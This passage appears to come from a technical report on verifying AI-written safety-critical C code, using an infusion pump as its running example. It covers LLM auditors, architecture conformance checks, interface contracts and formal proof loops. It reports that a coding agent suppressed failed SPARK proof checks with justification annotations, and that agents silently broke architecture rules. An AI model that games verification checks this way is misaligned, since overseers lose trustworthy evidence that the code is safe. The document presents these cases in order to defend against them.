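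Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine omissions in one group when it saw only the patches. On 15 omissions that the researchers created by deleting code, naming the missing item raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%. These are old or small models, but the result supports giving an auditor one explicit rule at a time. A rule such as "log every alarm before it sounds" names the item missing from `on_air_detected`.

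However, the rule has to be a real requirement. When GPT-4.1 reviewed 32 patches using organised but unchecked evidence, including a model's guesses about what might be missing, it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

### Why the error rates are hard to compare

NIO's "no false positives" and Jin and Chen's false rejection rates measure different things. A false rejection rate is the share of correct code that a checker rejects, whereas NIO looked at the share of reported problems that were wrong. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 checks, each of one rule against the code it governs, and the code breaks the rule in ten of them. If the auditor rejects 6% of correct code and catches half of the faults, it reports about 59 false alarms and five real faults. More than 90% of its findings are wrong, even though a 6% false rejection rate sounds low. This problem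 doesn't show in Jin and Chen's figures, because half of their programs were faulty, a far higher share than in a mature codebase.

codeAuditor still seems to have rejected much less than the models in Jin and Chen's experiment. At a false rejection rate of 26%, a hundred checks of correct code would give 26 false alarms, and the whole WiFi codebase gave eight findings. Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than the five models Jin and Chen tested. It also had explicit rules and the surrounding code, and its instructions required evidence of a violation. Any of these could explain the difference. But an auditor can also keep its false alarms low by missing faults, and because the NIO team didn't measure recall, its results can't rule that out.

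The size of the code could shift the error rates in either direction. A short benchmark function contains all the context the model needs, so missing context can't explain a false rejection. In a codebase like NIO's, the model may reject correct code because it never found the file where another function implements the required behavior, or accept faulty code because it never opened the file containing the fault.

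### When the auditor reports nothing

Kamba and colleagues measured recall on real code from Ethereum, a blockchain network whose independently written programs must all follow one specification. A security contest with 366 submissions had established 15 faults across ten codebases. Kamba and colleagues had Claude models extract properties from the specifications and check each codebase against them.

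The automatic process found eight of the 15 faults. It found all 15 after people added seven properties by hand, but the contest had already identified the faults by then. Eight out of 15 is the better guide to how many unknown faults such an auditor would find. The automatic process also found four real faults that were not among the contest's accepted findings. After automatic filtering, a third of its 72 findings were false alarms.

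The seven missing properties required either mathematical knowledge or a comparison of several specifications, and cross-cutting requirements call for that kind of comparison. The model could check the properties once it had them, so the weak step was extracting them. A stronger model may not help if nobody improves that step. On a separate set of C and C++ programs, the more capable models kept closer to the stated properties, while a weaker one strayed from them and found some real faults in doing so.

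If codeAuditor reports nothing about the pump's alarm log, the code may be correct, but it is also possible that ruleMiner never extracted the logging rule or that the auditor never opened the door switch's file. When a sound static analyser reports nothing, it has proved that the faults it covers are absent, whereas the same result from a language model only changes the probability that the code is correct. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one patch in six is wrong, keeping only those that Opus 5.5 accepts at medium effort raises the proportion of correct patches from 83% to 91%. About one accepted patch in 11 is still wrong.

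Running the same auditor again may add little. Opus gave the same verdict in all 20 reviews that Shen and colleagues repeated, and a wrong verdict could be just as repeatable. Using several models exposes more disagreement, which people then have to resolve. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), models that checked automated build scripts against a written checklist disagreed systematically. Even after another model had tried to settle the conflicts, 424 cases (43%) needed manual checking.

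Mutation testing can measure how often the auditor misses faults if the auditor, instead of the tests, is run on code with deliberately introduced faults. If the auditor catches all of 30 removed or misplaced log calls in the pump's code, it probably misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind. This doesn't test the extraction step, so someone also has to list the rules in a sample of the documents by hand and count how many ruleMiner found.

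The auditor can also give evidence when it decides that code meets a requirement. For the logging rule, it could list the functions it found that can sound an alarm, with the line that writes each log entry. A person could then check whether the list includes the door switch.

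## How is generated code checked against an architecture specification?

An ordinary program can list every call to `sounder_on()` and compare the callers with the architecture specification, which allows only the alarm manager to drive the sounder. Engineers call this conformance checking. It gives the same answer every time, and it works well for prohibitions, which are hard to test or to cover with trace links.

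### What the specification limits

An architecture specification for the pump might contain limits like these.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Calls | Only the alarm manager may drive the sounder |
| Shared data | Only the dose calculator may change the flow rate |
| Layers | Display code may call control code, but control code may not call display code |
| Timing | Logging an alarm may take at most 20 ms |
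| Memory | The alarm manager may use at most 2 KB of stack |
| Separation | A fault in the display code must not affect the code that stops the motor |

Separation matters most when parts of a program have different integrity levels. The pump's maker could develop the display under lighter rules than the motor control, but only after showing that a faulty display can't interfere with the motor. ISO 26262 calls this property freedom from interference.

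### Why coding agents break these limits

The easiest way to make a function work is often to ignore the architecture. Both `sounder_on()` and a call to the alarm manager make the pump beep, but `sounder_on()` is more direct. *ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from the code editor VS Code, in which an agent has to add a small function that tidies file paths. The function belongs in the bottom layer, where the whole program can use it, but an agent focused on its task may put it elsewhere.

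Sometimes the architecture makes a feature harder to write. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had agents build a web service for managing tasks. Its components were allowed to communicate only through an event bus, which passes messages between them. When somebody commented on a task, the service had to notify the person assigned to that task. The comment component didn't have that person's name and wasn't allowed to call the task component to get it. In the best versions, the router that receives all requests supplied the name, but some others silently broke the rule.

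Canedo also ran three trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the list of features but no architecture. All three programs implemented every feature, but none had an event bus. This suggests that an agent can't be relied on to produce a project's architecture without being given it.

Many design rules exist only in old discussions between developers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected 1,787 design constraints, not all of them architectural, from code reviews in six open-source projects. One requires a file-locking function in Django to catch only one specific error, but an agent's patch caught a family of errors. On problems from SWE-bench Verified, 70% to 77% of the agents' patches passed the tests, but 36% to 43% broke at least one constraint. Passing the tests had almost no statistical association with obeying the constraints.

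Agents then received the relevant constraints and revised their patches. On a harder set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell only from 37% to 31%. Language models judged the patches, and people agreed with their judgments only 81% of the time, so some of the remaining violations may be the judges' mistakes.

Even a written rule can conflict with the code around it. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session. They checked 184 rules about which code may depend on which, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. One project told agents not to import a certain library in its business code, but that code already imported it in 107 places, so an agent that copies the surrounding code will break the rule.

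Ghimire and Damian confirmed only 14 new violations in 7,480 commits to these projects. The rate was 0.29% for commits made with an agent's help and 0.16% for the others, but 14 violations are too few to show a real difference. All these projects had written rules, so the low rates may not apply to unwritten rules.

### Comparing the intended structure with the code

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, described the basic method of conformance checking.

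1. An engineer lists the intended components and the relations between them, such as which may call which.
2. A tool extracts the actual relations from the source code, for example every call from one function to another.
3. The engineer writes a mapping that assigns files or functions to components.
4. The tool uses the mapping to turn calls between functions into calls between components, and compares these with the intended ones.

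If *H* is the set of intended relations and *C* is the set found in the code, the results are:

- agreements: *H* ∩ *C*, the relations in both sets
- violations: *C* \ *H*, the relations found only in the code
- absences: *H* \ *C*, the relations found only in the specification

Murphy and colleagues call the agreements convergences and the violations divergences. In one of their examples, a developer compared his idea of how Unix systems manage memory with NetBSD, a system of 250,000 lines of C. The tool sorted more than 15,000 calls using a mapping of only seven lines, since one line could cover every file with "pager" in its name. The comparison took 20 seconds on a 1990s computer. It showed that the file system called the pager, which the developer hadn't expected. He looked at those calls and concluded that they were deliberate optimisations. A violation can therefore mean that the specification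 is wrong or out of date, so someone has to decide whether to correct the specification or the code.

The mapping can also hide violations. An engineer may leave parts of the program out of it, which saves work when exploring unfamiliar code. But in a safety check, if a coding agent adds a file that matches no line in the mapping, the tool will ignore every call in that file. The check should therefore fail whenever it finds an unmapped file.

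### The pump function under a conformance check

Suppose that in the pump's specification, the air detector calls the motor driver and the alarm manager, and the alarm manager calls the log and the sounder driver. The air detector contains only `on_air_detected`, which calls `motor_stop()` and `sounder_on()`. The alarm manager already handles alarms from other components.

| Relation | In the specification | In the code | Result |
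|---|---|---|---|
| Air detector → motor driver | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Air detector → sounder driver | No | Yes | Violation |
| Air detector → alarm manager | Yes | No | Absence |
| Alarm manager → log | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Alarm manager → sounder driver | Yes | Yes | Agreement |

The check catches the direct call to the sounder, which static analysis with general rules and tests from outside the pump both miss. It doesn't report the missing log entry. The specification doesn't require the air detector to call the log, and the alarm manager calls the log for other alarms, so the check counts the relation between the alarm manager and the log as an agreement.

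The absence in the third row is a useful hint, because sending the alarm through the alarm manager would probably get it logged too. But if the air detector also called the alarm manager to report a broken sensor, the relation would no longer be absent, even though `on_air_detected` still bypassed the alarm manager.

Sending every alarm through the alarm manager doesn't guarantee correct logging either.

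```c
void alarm_raise(alarm_t a) {
    sounder_on();
    log_write(a);
}
```

The architecture allows both calls, so the check passes. The function still breaks the logging rule, because it sounds the alarm before logging it.

### Dependency rules and what they miss

Many current tools check a list of rules instead of a complete set of relations. A rule might forbid code in the `core` folder from importing anything from the `adapters` folder. The tool reads the import statements in each file, works out which folder or library each one refers to, and reports the forbidden ones. *ContextCov* gives this feedback to the agent while the agent is still working, and uses a language model to check rules that depend on the code's intent. A list of prohibitions is quicker to write than a full model, but it doesn't reveal when the code lacks a relation that the architecture requires.

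Architecture checks can miss violations because the tools don't detect every dependency. *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* describes a test of ten tools on Java code containing 34 kinds of dependency. According to Ghimire and Damian, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies on average. Their own import checker also missed some. When they examined 40 rules that the checker had found intact, five were broken.

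Turning a sentence into a rule that a program can check also causes errors. Their checker reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but human review confirmed only 33. Most of the other 18 were reported because the check didn't match what the sentence meant, for instance by ignoring an exception. Of 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, the researchers could check only 176 against the code.

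Checking imports is particularly weak for C. A C file can declare `sounder_on()` itself and call it without including the sounder's header file, so a tool that looks only at included files misses the call. Catching it requires examining the calls themselves, which the text searches behind Zinovyeva and colleagues' architecture scores can't do either.

### Does the format of the specification matter?

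Canedo's main experiment, from August 2026, tested whether agents follow an architecture better in some formats than in others. The task-management service had seven components, 25 routes (addresses at which the service accepts requests) and six strict rules, such as that no component may read another's data. Canedo described it in five ways:

- ordinary prose
- Mermaid diagrams, which are diagrams written as text, with numbered rules and the reasons for the main decisions
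- OpenAPI, a formal description of a web interface, with diagrams and rules
- C4, a description of the system at several levels of detail
- TypeScript interfaces, which declare each component's functions in code, with rules about which files may import which

Six models each built the service three times from each description, making 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6, blind to the description format, then scored every program from 1 to 10 for adherence to the architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules. The table shows the average of the four scores.

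| Format | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.83 | 5.75 |
| Mermaid | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.42 | 6.92 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| OpenAPI | 8.42 | 6.58 | 7.25 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.42 | 6.75 | 6.67 | 6.83 |
| TypeScript | 8.42 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 6.83 | 4.50 | 6.67 |

Canedo concludes that structured formats mostly help weaker models. The format made almost no difference to Sonnet, while Haiku scored lowest with prose. But GPT-5's scores varied slightly more than those of the weaker GPT-5-mini. With three trials for each combination, many of the differences could be due to chance.

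Having a description at all mattered much more. Sonnet's three programs without any architecture averaged 5.08, against 8.42 with prose.

Automated tests measured how many of the 25 routes each program provided and how well it matched the specified components, communication and file layout. They also checked whether one service imported another. All six models scored 100% for overall compliance only when the specification was in TypeScript. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided a third of the routes when working from prose and all of them from TypeScript.

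The automatic scores are hard to trust. Gemini 2.5 Pro's TypeScript programs also scored 100% for compliance, yet the judge gave them the lowest average in the table. The programs that Sonnet wrote without an architecture scored 96.8% and had no violations, although they lacked the event bus that the whole design depended on. A program whose parts all share one data store may contain no forbidden imports.

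In 11 of the 90 trials, the import checker found no forbidden imports but the judge scored compliance with the rules at 5 out of 10 or lower. Some of these programs passed one service to another at startup, so the services could call each other directly without an import. The judge also made mistakes, and once gave a 10 to a program with a forbidden import. When GPT-5 rescored a sample, its compliance scores averaged more than a point higher than Sonnet's and correlated only weakly with them (0.37).

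Following an architecture can also make programs work less well. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had agents build the same web service with more and more structural requirements. Among the combinations of model and agent software that did reasonably well without these requirements, the share of test checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all the requirements applied. Requiring a layered architecture alone lowered the share by about nine points, and requiring a particular database lowered it by more. Faulty behaviour caused most of the 30-point drop, which was still 28 points when violations of the required structure were ignored. A program that passes a conformance check therefore needs functional tests as much as any other.

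Both experiments used web services, and their models are no longer the best available. Neither tested timing limits, and Canedo didn't include the formats engineers use for embedded systems, such as AADL and SysML.

### Interface contracts for truck software

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) presents VerNFR, a checker for the software that controls Scania trucks. That software is much closer to the pump's. VerNFR checks non-functional requirements, which here are rules about how a module is built and how it interacts with others. A module is one `.c` file with its `.h` file, and an interface contract lists what it may do. A contract for the pump's air detector could look like this.

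```
module air_detector {
  entry_functions: { void on_air_detected(void) }
  external_calls: {
    motor.h: { void motor_stop(void) },
    alarm.h: { void alarm_raise(alarm_t) }
  }
}
```

Other modules may call only `on_air_detected`, and the air detector may call only the two functions under `external_calls`. VerNFR would reject the call to `sounder_on()`. It wouldn't reject the air detector for never calling `alarm_raise()`, because the listed calls are allowed but not required.

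The researchers wrote 17 rules, 11 about control flow and six about data. Several prevent code from bypassing the list of permitted calls. Code may not use function pointers, which could call the sounder without naming it, or fixed memory addresses, which could reach the sounder's hardware directly. Variables shared within a file must be invisible to other modules, so that modules can't affect each other by changing them. These rules suit application code, but the pump's sounder driver would need an exception.

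An interface contract can also specify the order of calls. For the alarm manager, `log_write < sounder_on` would forbid the version of `alarm_raise` that sounds the alarm before writing the log entry. VerNFR doesn't check call order yet, and Amilon and colleagues expect this to be the hardest rule to implement. Even if implemented, the rule might be too weak for the pump. Their examples are of tasks such as initialising a sensor once before reading it many times. If the rule requires only that some log entry come before the sounder, the first alarm's entry would satisfy it for every later alarm. A functional contract, which describes what a function must achieve, can require an entry for each alarm.

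The researchers tried VerNFR on two Scania modules. SFLD warns the driver when the steering fluid is low, and SGMM blocks the gearbox valves when the engine might run too fast. The engineers' versions of both modules passed in under 15 seconds. This is weak evidence that the modules make only permitted calls, because the researchers had taken the list of permitted calls from the same code. For a new module, somebody would have to work out the list from the documents. Writing each interface contract took about one working day of the roughly two weeks needed for all of a module's formal specifications.

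Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o also wrote the modules from the requirements, and six of the results were reported. A separate tool tried to prove that each module met its functional contracts, and another checked it against MISRA C.

| Model | Module | Interface contract in the prompt | Functional proof | MISRA check | VerNFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | SGMM | Yes | Passed | Passed | Passed |
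| Sonnet 4.6 | SGMM | No | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| GPT-4o | SGMM | Yes | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Sonnet 4.6 | SFLD | Yes | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
| Sonnet 4.6 | SFLD | No | Timed out | Failed | Passed |
| GPT-4o | SFLD | Yes | Timed out | Failed | Passed |

All six modules passed VerNFR, including the two that Sonnet wrote without seeing the interface contract. The prompts still included the header files, and Sonnet could probably tell which functions to use from their descriptive names. VerNFR needed the contract to check the modules, because it gets its list of permitted calls from there.

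Since no generated module failed, the trial doesn't show how reliably VerNFR catches violations in a model's code. VerNFR did reject a small module that the researchers had written to break the rules. A better test would give a model an easy way to break them, such as a header file that declares both `alarm_raise()` and `sounder_on()`.

### Timing, memory and separation

Source code doesn't show how long a function takes to run. If a coding agent makes `log_write()` retry when the memory chip is busy, every call still follows the architecture, but the function may exceed its 20-millisecond limit. Engineers therefore estimate the worst-case execution time, the longest the code could take on the target processor. For a simple processor, an analysis tool can often calculate an upper bound on this time from the compiled program and a model of the hardware.

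Multicore processors make this much harder because the cores share memory and often a cache, a small store of recently used data. For example, `log_write()` might take 12 milliseconds when the other core is idle, but 25 when display code on that core is redrawing the screen and competing for memory. Engineers have to identify what the cores share and measure the code on the real hardware while the other cores use those resources as heavily as possible. Even then, they may not trigger the worst combination. Reserving part of the cache or memory bandwidth for each core makes the result easier to justify.

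Stack use is easier to check. A compiler can report how much each function needs, and a tool can add up the amounts along the deepest chain of calls. The result is reliable only if the tool can identify every possible call, which is another reason to forbid function pointers. Engineers also have to allow extra stack space for interrupts, which can start at any moment.

A conformance check for separation can show that the display code never calls the motor driver, but not that it never overwrites the motor's data by mistake. A sound static analyser can rule out many such errors, and many processors have memory protection that blocks writes outside a permitted area. Someone has to check that the protection has the right settings and that the program turns it on. Scania's SGMM module calls a function that turns on memory checks and later calls another to leave the protected state. Its interface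 contract specifies the order of these calls, but following that order doesn't prove that the checks would stop a bad write. To test the pump's protection, engineers can make the display code attempt a forbidden write and confirm that the hardware blocks it. They can also put the display code into an endless loop and check that the motor still stops within 200 milliseconds.

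## Can generated code be proved to meet its requirements?

A conformance check can confirm that the pump's air detector calls only permitted functions, but it can't confirm that every alarm gets its own log entry. Deductive verification, a form of formal verification, can prove that the logging requirement holds in every possible run. An engineer writes a contract for each function. One program then turns the contract and the code into mathematical statements, and another tries to prove them.

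### A contract for the pump function

A contract's precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and its postcondition states what must be true when it returns. Its frame condition lists the only things the function may change. Engineers can write contracts for C code in the ACSL language, which marks these parts with the keywords `requires`, `ensures` and `assigns`.

Suppose `alarm_raise()` writes the log entry and leaves a request for the alarm manager, which switches on the sounder when it next runs, a few milliseconds later. The air detector's function could then have this contract.

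```c
/*@ requires log_count < LOG_SIZE;
    assigns  motor_running, alarm_log[log_count],
             log_count, alarm_request;
    ensures  motor_running == 0;
    ensures  log_count == \old(log_count) + 1;
    ensures  alarm_log[\old(log_count)] == AIR;
    ensures  alarm_request == 1;
*/
void on_air_detected(void);
```

`\old(log_count)` is the number of log entries when the function starts. `motor_running` could be a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and here represents the state of the physical motor.

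The language model's version calls `motor_stop()` and then `sounder_on()`. According to their contracts, `motor_stop()` changes only `motor_running`, and `sounder_on()` changes only `sounder_active`. Calling `sounder_on()` directly violates the `assigns` clause, because `sounder_active` isn't on its list. The missing log entry violates the clause `log_count == \old(log_count) + 1`. If the model replaces `sounder_on()` with `alarm_raise(AIR)`, the function can satisfy the whole contract.

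The `assigns` clause catches the direct call only because the alarm manager sounds the alarm later. The clause must cover everything that the called functions change. If `alarm_raise()` switched on the sounder itself, the clause would have to include `sounder_active`, and a direct call to `sounder_on()` would satisfy it too. Amilon and colleagues built VerNFR partly because a functional proof can succeed on code that makes a forbidden call.

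### How the proof works

WP, a plugin for the open-source C analysis platform Frama-C, checks code against ACSL contracts. *AutoICE* (2025) explains that WP generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the code to meet its contract, and passes them to solvers such as Z3 and Alt-Ergo.

WP is short for "weakest precondition". The method starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code, calculating what must be true before each statement. For an assignment, it substitutes the new value into the condition. If *n* is the number of log entries at the start, the postcondition is `log_count == n + 1`. Before `log_count = log_count + 1`, the condition becomes `log_count + 1 == n + 1`, which is true because `log_count` equals *n*.

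Neither call in the model's version changes `log_count`, so the condition reaches the start of the function unaltered. The table shows what the solver would have to prove.

| Part of the contract | Proof obligation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame condition | `sounder_active` is on the permitted list | False |
| Motor off | 0 = 0 | Proved |
| One more log entry | *n* = *n* + 1 | False for every *n* |
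| The new entry is for air | Whatever was in position *n* already equals `AIR` | Can't be proved |
| Alarm requested | A request was already waiting | Can't be proved |

The solver searches for values that would make an obligation false. If it proves that none exist, the obligation holds for every input, including untested ones. It may also run out of time before proving or disproving the obligation. An `if` statement requires a proof for both branches. A loop needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass, because the solver can't try every possible number of passes.

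When one function calls another, WP must prove that the called function's precondition holds and can then rely on its postcondition. For the sensor driver, which calls `on_air_detected`, WP must therefore prove that the log has room for another entry. The proof fails because the log may be full. This failure exposes the gap in the pump's logging standard, and somebody has to decide what the pump should do when the log is full.

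### Letting a model try until the proof succeeds

A language model and a verifier can work in a loop.

1. An engineer supplies the contract, the requirement in prose and the header files.
2. The model writes the function.
3. The compiler and the verifier check it.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the error, for example that `on_air_detected` changes `sounder_active`, and tries again.
5. The loop ends when the verifier has proved every obligation or the attempts run out.

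*VeCoGen* (2024) used such a loop to write C and solved 13 of 15 problems from programming competitions. *LLM4PLC* (2024) used a similar loop for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run industrial machinery. In *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs*, Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware use one model to write the C and another to help build the proof. They restrict how the first model writes programs because some correct code is very hard to verify.

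The project doesn't need to trust the model about anything the verifier proves. A proof covers every input, however many attempts the model made. Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong version is more likely to pass them by luck if the model tries a thousand times. Even with a proof, more attempts make it more likely that a wrong version will pass because of a gap in the contract. For example, if the contract didn't say which alarm to log, a function that logged a low-battery alarm instead of an air alarm could pass.

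Amilon and colleagues also let the model write contracts for its own helper functions. The verifier checks that each helper meets its contract and uses those contracts to check that the main function meets the engineer's contract, so a wrong helper contract makes the proof fail.

The loop is safe only if the agent can't weaken the check. An engineer at AdaCore, which sells tools for the formally verifiable programming language SPARK, asked an agent to prove that its code had no run-time errors. The agent couldn't prove much, and it filled the code with annotations that marked the failed checks as justified. A project should therefore keep the main contracts and the verifier's settings where the agent can't edit them, and reject any new annotation that makes the verifier assume something without proof.

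### What people still have to trust

Someone has to trust that the contract correctly expresses the requirement. A fault in the verifier could also make it accept a false proof. A proof assistant such as Rocq, which Mukherjee and colleagues use, reduces this risk because a small program checks every step of the finished proof, regardless of how the model found it.

Contracts for code outside the proof are assumptions. For the Scania truck modules, engineers wrote contracts for the database functions that the modules call, and WP took those contracts as true. On the pump, the contract for `motor_stop()` is an assumption about electronics, so the proof would still succeed if the wire to the motor's relay were broken. AdaCore promises to check or document every assumption behind SPARK's proofs, but the project team still has to confirm that the documented ones hold for its own product.

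A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which could translate correct C into faulty machine code. Recent projects avoid this dependence by proving properties of the compiled program. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 compiled open-source libraries.

Sometimes a proof covers only a rewritten copy of the code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote parts of a software toolkit in Lean, a language for proofs, and found enough faults for 16 sets of corrections. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the original code is correct, because the Lean version could differ from the original exactly where the original is wrong.

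### How often models write provable car software

*Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* (Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on three safety-critical modules from industry. The models received four kinds of prompt, with or without a worked example and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. They wrote 800 programs for each module, and a verifier checked each program against its functional contracts.

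| Module | Programs proved, out of 800 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 540 | 67.5% |
| Second | 59 | 7.4% |
| Third | 46 | 5.8% |

The difference between the modules is very large. An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024), suggests a reason, although it may have used different modules. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo seven combinations of formal and prose specifications for three Scania modules. Each model had one attempt at each combination.

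| Module | Formal requirements | Lines of original code | Programs fully proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power steering | 5 | 150 | 10 of 14 |
| Steering fluid warning | 10 | 200 | 1 of 14 |
| Brake lights | 17 | 400 | 1 of 14 |

A proof succeeds only if every obligation is proved, so the chance of success falls quickly with more requirements. If a model got each requirement right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right 59% of the time but all 17 only 17% of the time. Two of GPT-4 Turbo's brake-light programs failed with 39 of 40 obligations proved. The steering fluid module is also harder because it gives a warning only after the fluid level has been low for some time, so it has to keep information between runs.

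The models wrote six programs from high-level prose instructions alone. None passed, and the best met half of its obligations.

The low success rates in the 2025 study are less discouraging than they look, because the verifier automatically rejects failed attempts. If each attempt at the third module had the same 5.8% chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one proved program about 95% of the time. But the successes may have come mostly from a few models, so a project's choice of model would matter.

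Some proofs may also fail even though the program is correct. In Amilon and colleagues' later trial, WP proved all 80 obligations for the engineers' 88-line steering fluid module in about eight seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote versions with 179 and 183 lines, and WP hadn't finished proving either after ten minutes. The longer code may have been correct but hard to prove. An engineer can give the solver more time, but asking the model for simpler code may be more useful.

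A successful proof still left some rules unchecked. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues checked requirements outside the functional contracts with an industrial static analyser and human reviewers. The programs often met these too, and the usual faults were accessing the same data more than once or giving variables a wider scope than necessary. On the pump, if a function reads the air sensor twice and the value changes in between, one part of the function may act as though there is air in the line and another part as though there isn't.

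### Proof tools in 2026

Frame conditions are easy to get wrong in C because two pointers can refer to the same memory. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds two numbers from a buffer and stores the sum elsewhere. With 3 and 5 in the buffer, the answer should be 8. If the caller asks the function to store the sum where the 5 is, the function overwrites the 5 with the 3 before reading it, so it adds 3 and 3 and stores 6. An existing tool had generated a contract that allowed this call, and Frama-C proved the contract in full.

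AutoFraming first analyses the code to find which memory a function reads and writes, and where an overlap could change the result. It turns these findings into fixed clauses in the function's contract. A language model then writes the rest of the contract and repairs failed proofs, and the tool rejects any repair that removes or weakens a fixed clause. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoFraming produced acceptable frame conditions for 78 of 84 functions from real programs, including embedded operating systems. The existing tool did so for 28, even though the solvers had proved 94% of its obligations. Without the fixed clauses, AutoFraming succeeded on 54. The researchers left out functions whose frames need more advanced mathematical definitions, so the success rate on a whole codebase would be lower.

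AutoFraming describes what the code does, not what the requirements allow. Given the faulty `on_air_detected`, it would add the sounder to the list of things the function may change, and the proof would succeed. For a requirement such as the pump's alarm manager rule, the frame condition has to come from the architecture specification. AutoFraming is more useful for the many ordinary functions that need accurate frames before anyone can prove anything about their callers.

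AdaCore's GNAT Foundry, presented in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (November 2026), is a commercial version of the generate-and-prove loop that combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs. The company advertises that it "proves every line", but this could refer to very different levels of proof. At the level AdaCore calls Silver, a SPARK proof rules out run-time errors, but the faulty pump function could still pass. At Platinum, the proof covers the full functional specification.

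AdaCore's other examples show that the approach needs a formal specification. In one demonstration, an engineer gave an AI tool the contract for a binary search, and the proof exposed a couple of faulty corner cases in the generated code. AdaCore also reports that AI wrote and proved Platinum-level code for three cryptographic functions without human guidance. The AI worked from formal specifications by the US National Security Agency, but the pump's four rules have no such specification. These examples come from the vendor and don't show how often GNAT Foundry would succeed on a customer's project.

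Agents can now write millions of lines of proof. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) describes four weeks of work on key security properties of the messaging program Signal. People wrote 26,000 lines, about one for every 250 that the agents wrote. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs take less effort to write, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions, which seems right. This bottleneck is a particular problem for requirements that apply to a whole program.

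### Requirements that bind the whole program

The contract for `on_air_detected` covers only the air alarm. The logging rule requires that when any alarm starts sounding, the log already contains an entry for it. This is a temporal property, meaning that it depends on the order of events. A postcondition describes only the state when a function returns. If `alarm_raise()` switches on the sounder and then writes the log entry, it finishes in the same state as a version that does them in the right order, so a postcondition can't distinguish the two.

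Engineers can turn the logging rule into an invariant, a statement that must stay true as the program runs. They add two ghost variables, `entries` for the number of alarms logged and `soundings` for the number sounded, and require

`soundings <= entries`

`log_write()` adds one to `entries`, and `sounder_on()` adds one to `soundings`. The contract for `sounder_on()` therefore needs the precondition `soundings < entries`, and every call to it creates a proof obligation. The proof fails for the version that sounds the alarm first, because the two counts may be equal at that point. It also fails if a ninth alarm source, added later, calls `sounder_on()` without logging, even if the programmer has never heard of the logging rule. Nobody has to find the affected code first, which is a major advantage over trace links and language-model auditors.

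The counters are still too crude, because a program could log the air alarm twice and then sound a battery alarm without logging it. Preventing this requires recording which alarm each log entry belongs to, which makes the contracts longer and the proofs harder.

Each of the pump's rules creates obligations in different places.

| Rule | Formal version | Code it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the motor within 200 ms | The motor is off when the function returns; the time limit needs a separate analysis | The air detector and the motor driver |
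| Raise an alarm at any stop the user did not order | The motor is running, the user stopped it, or there is an alarm | Every function that can change any of these |
| Log every alarm before it sounds | `soundings <= entries` | Every function that logs or sounds an alarm |
| Only the alarm manager may drive the sounder | `sounder_active` stays the same | Every function outside the alarm manager |

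The contracts have to be compatible with one another. If somebody adds a retry counter to `log_write()`, the frame conditions of `log_write()`, `alarm_raise()`, `on_air_detected` and everything that calls them must include the counter. If a function has no contract, the verifier has to assume it might change anything, including the two alarm counts, and the proofs of its callers will probably fail. A coding agent could make all the necessary edits in minutes. But an agent allowed to extend frame conditions could also add `sounder_active` to one, so a person has to approve the changes that matter for safety.

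Some tools reduce the repetition. Amilon and colleagues describe MetAcsl, which lets an engineer state a property once and then adds it to the individual functions as ordinary ACSL. It would suit the alarm manager rule. MetAcsl can't express the order of calls, but another Frama-C plugin, Aoraï, can. The engineer gives it a diagram of the permitted sequences of calls, and it checks that every run of the program follows one of them.

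Invariants can also be false for a moment. `on_air_detected` stops the motor before it requests an alarm, so between the two calls the pump has stopped without being ordered to and there is no alarm. Verifiers usually allow this as long as the invariant is true again when the function returns. But an interrupt could arrive between the calls and run other code whose proof relied on the invariant. Patil and colleagues note that each Scania module runs one step at a time, but the system as a whole doesn't. To extend a proof to the whole system, engineers have to show that interrupts and other tasks can't interfere, or use a harder method that considers the possible interleavings.

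### What proof costs

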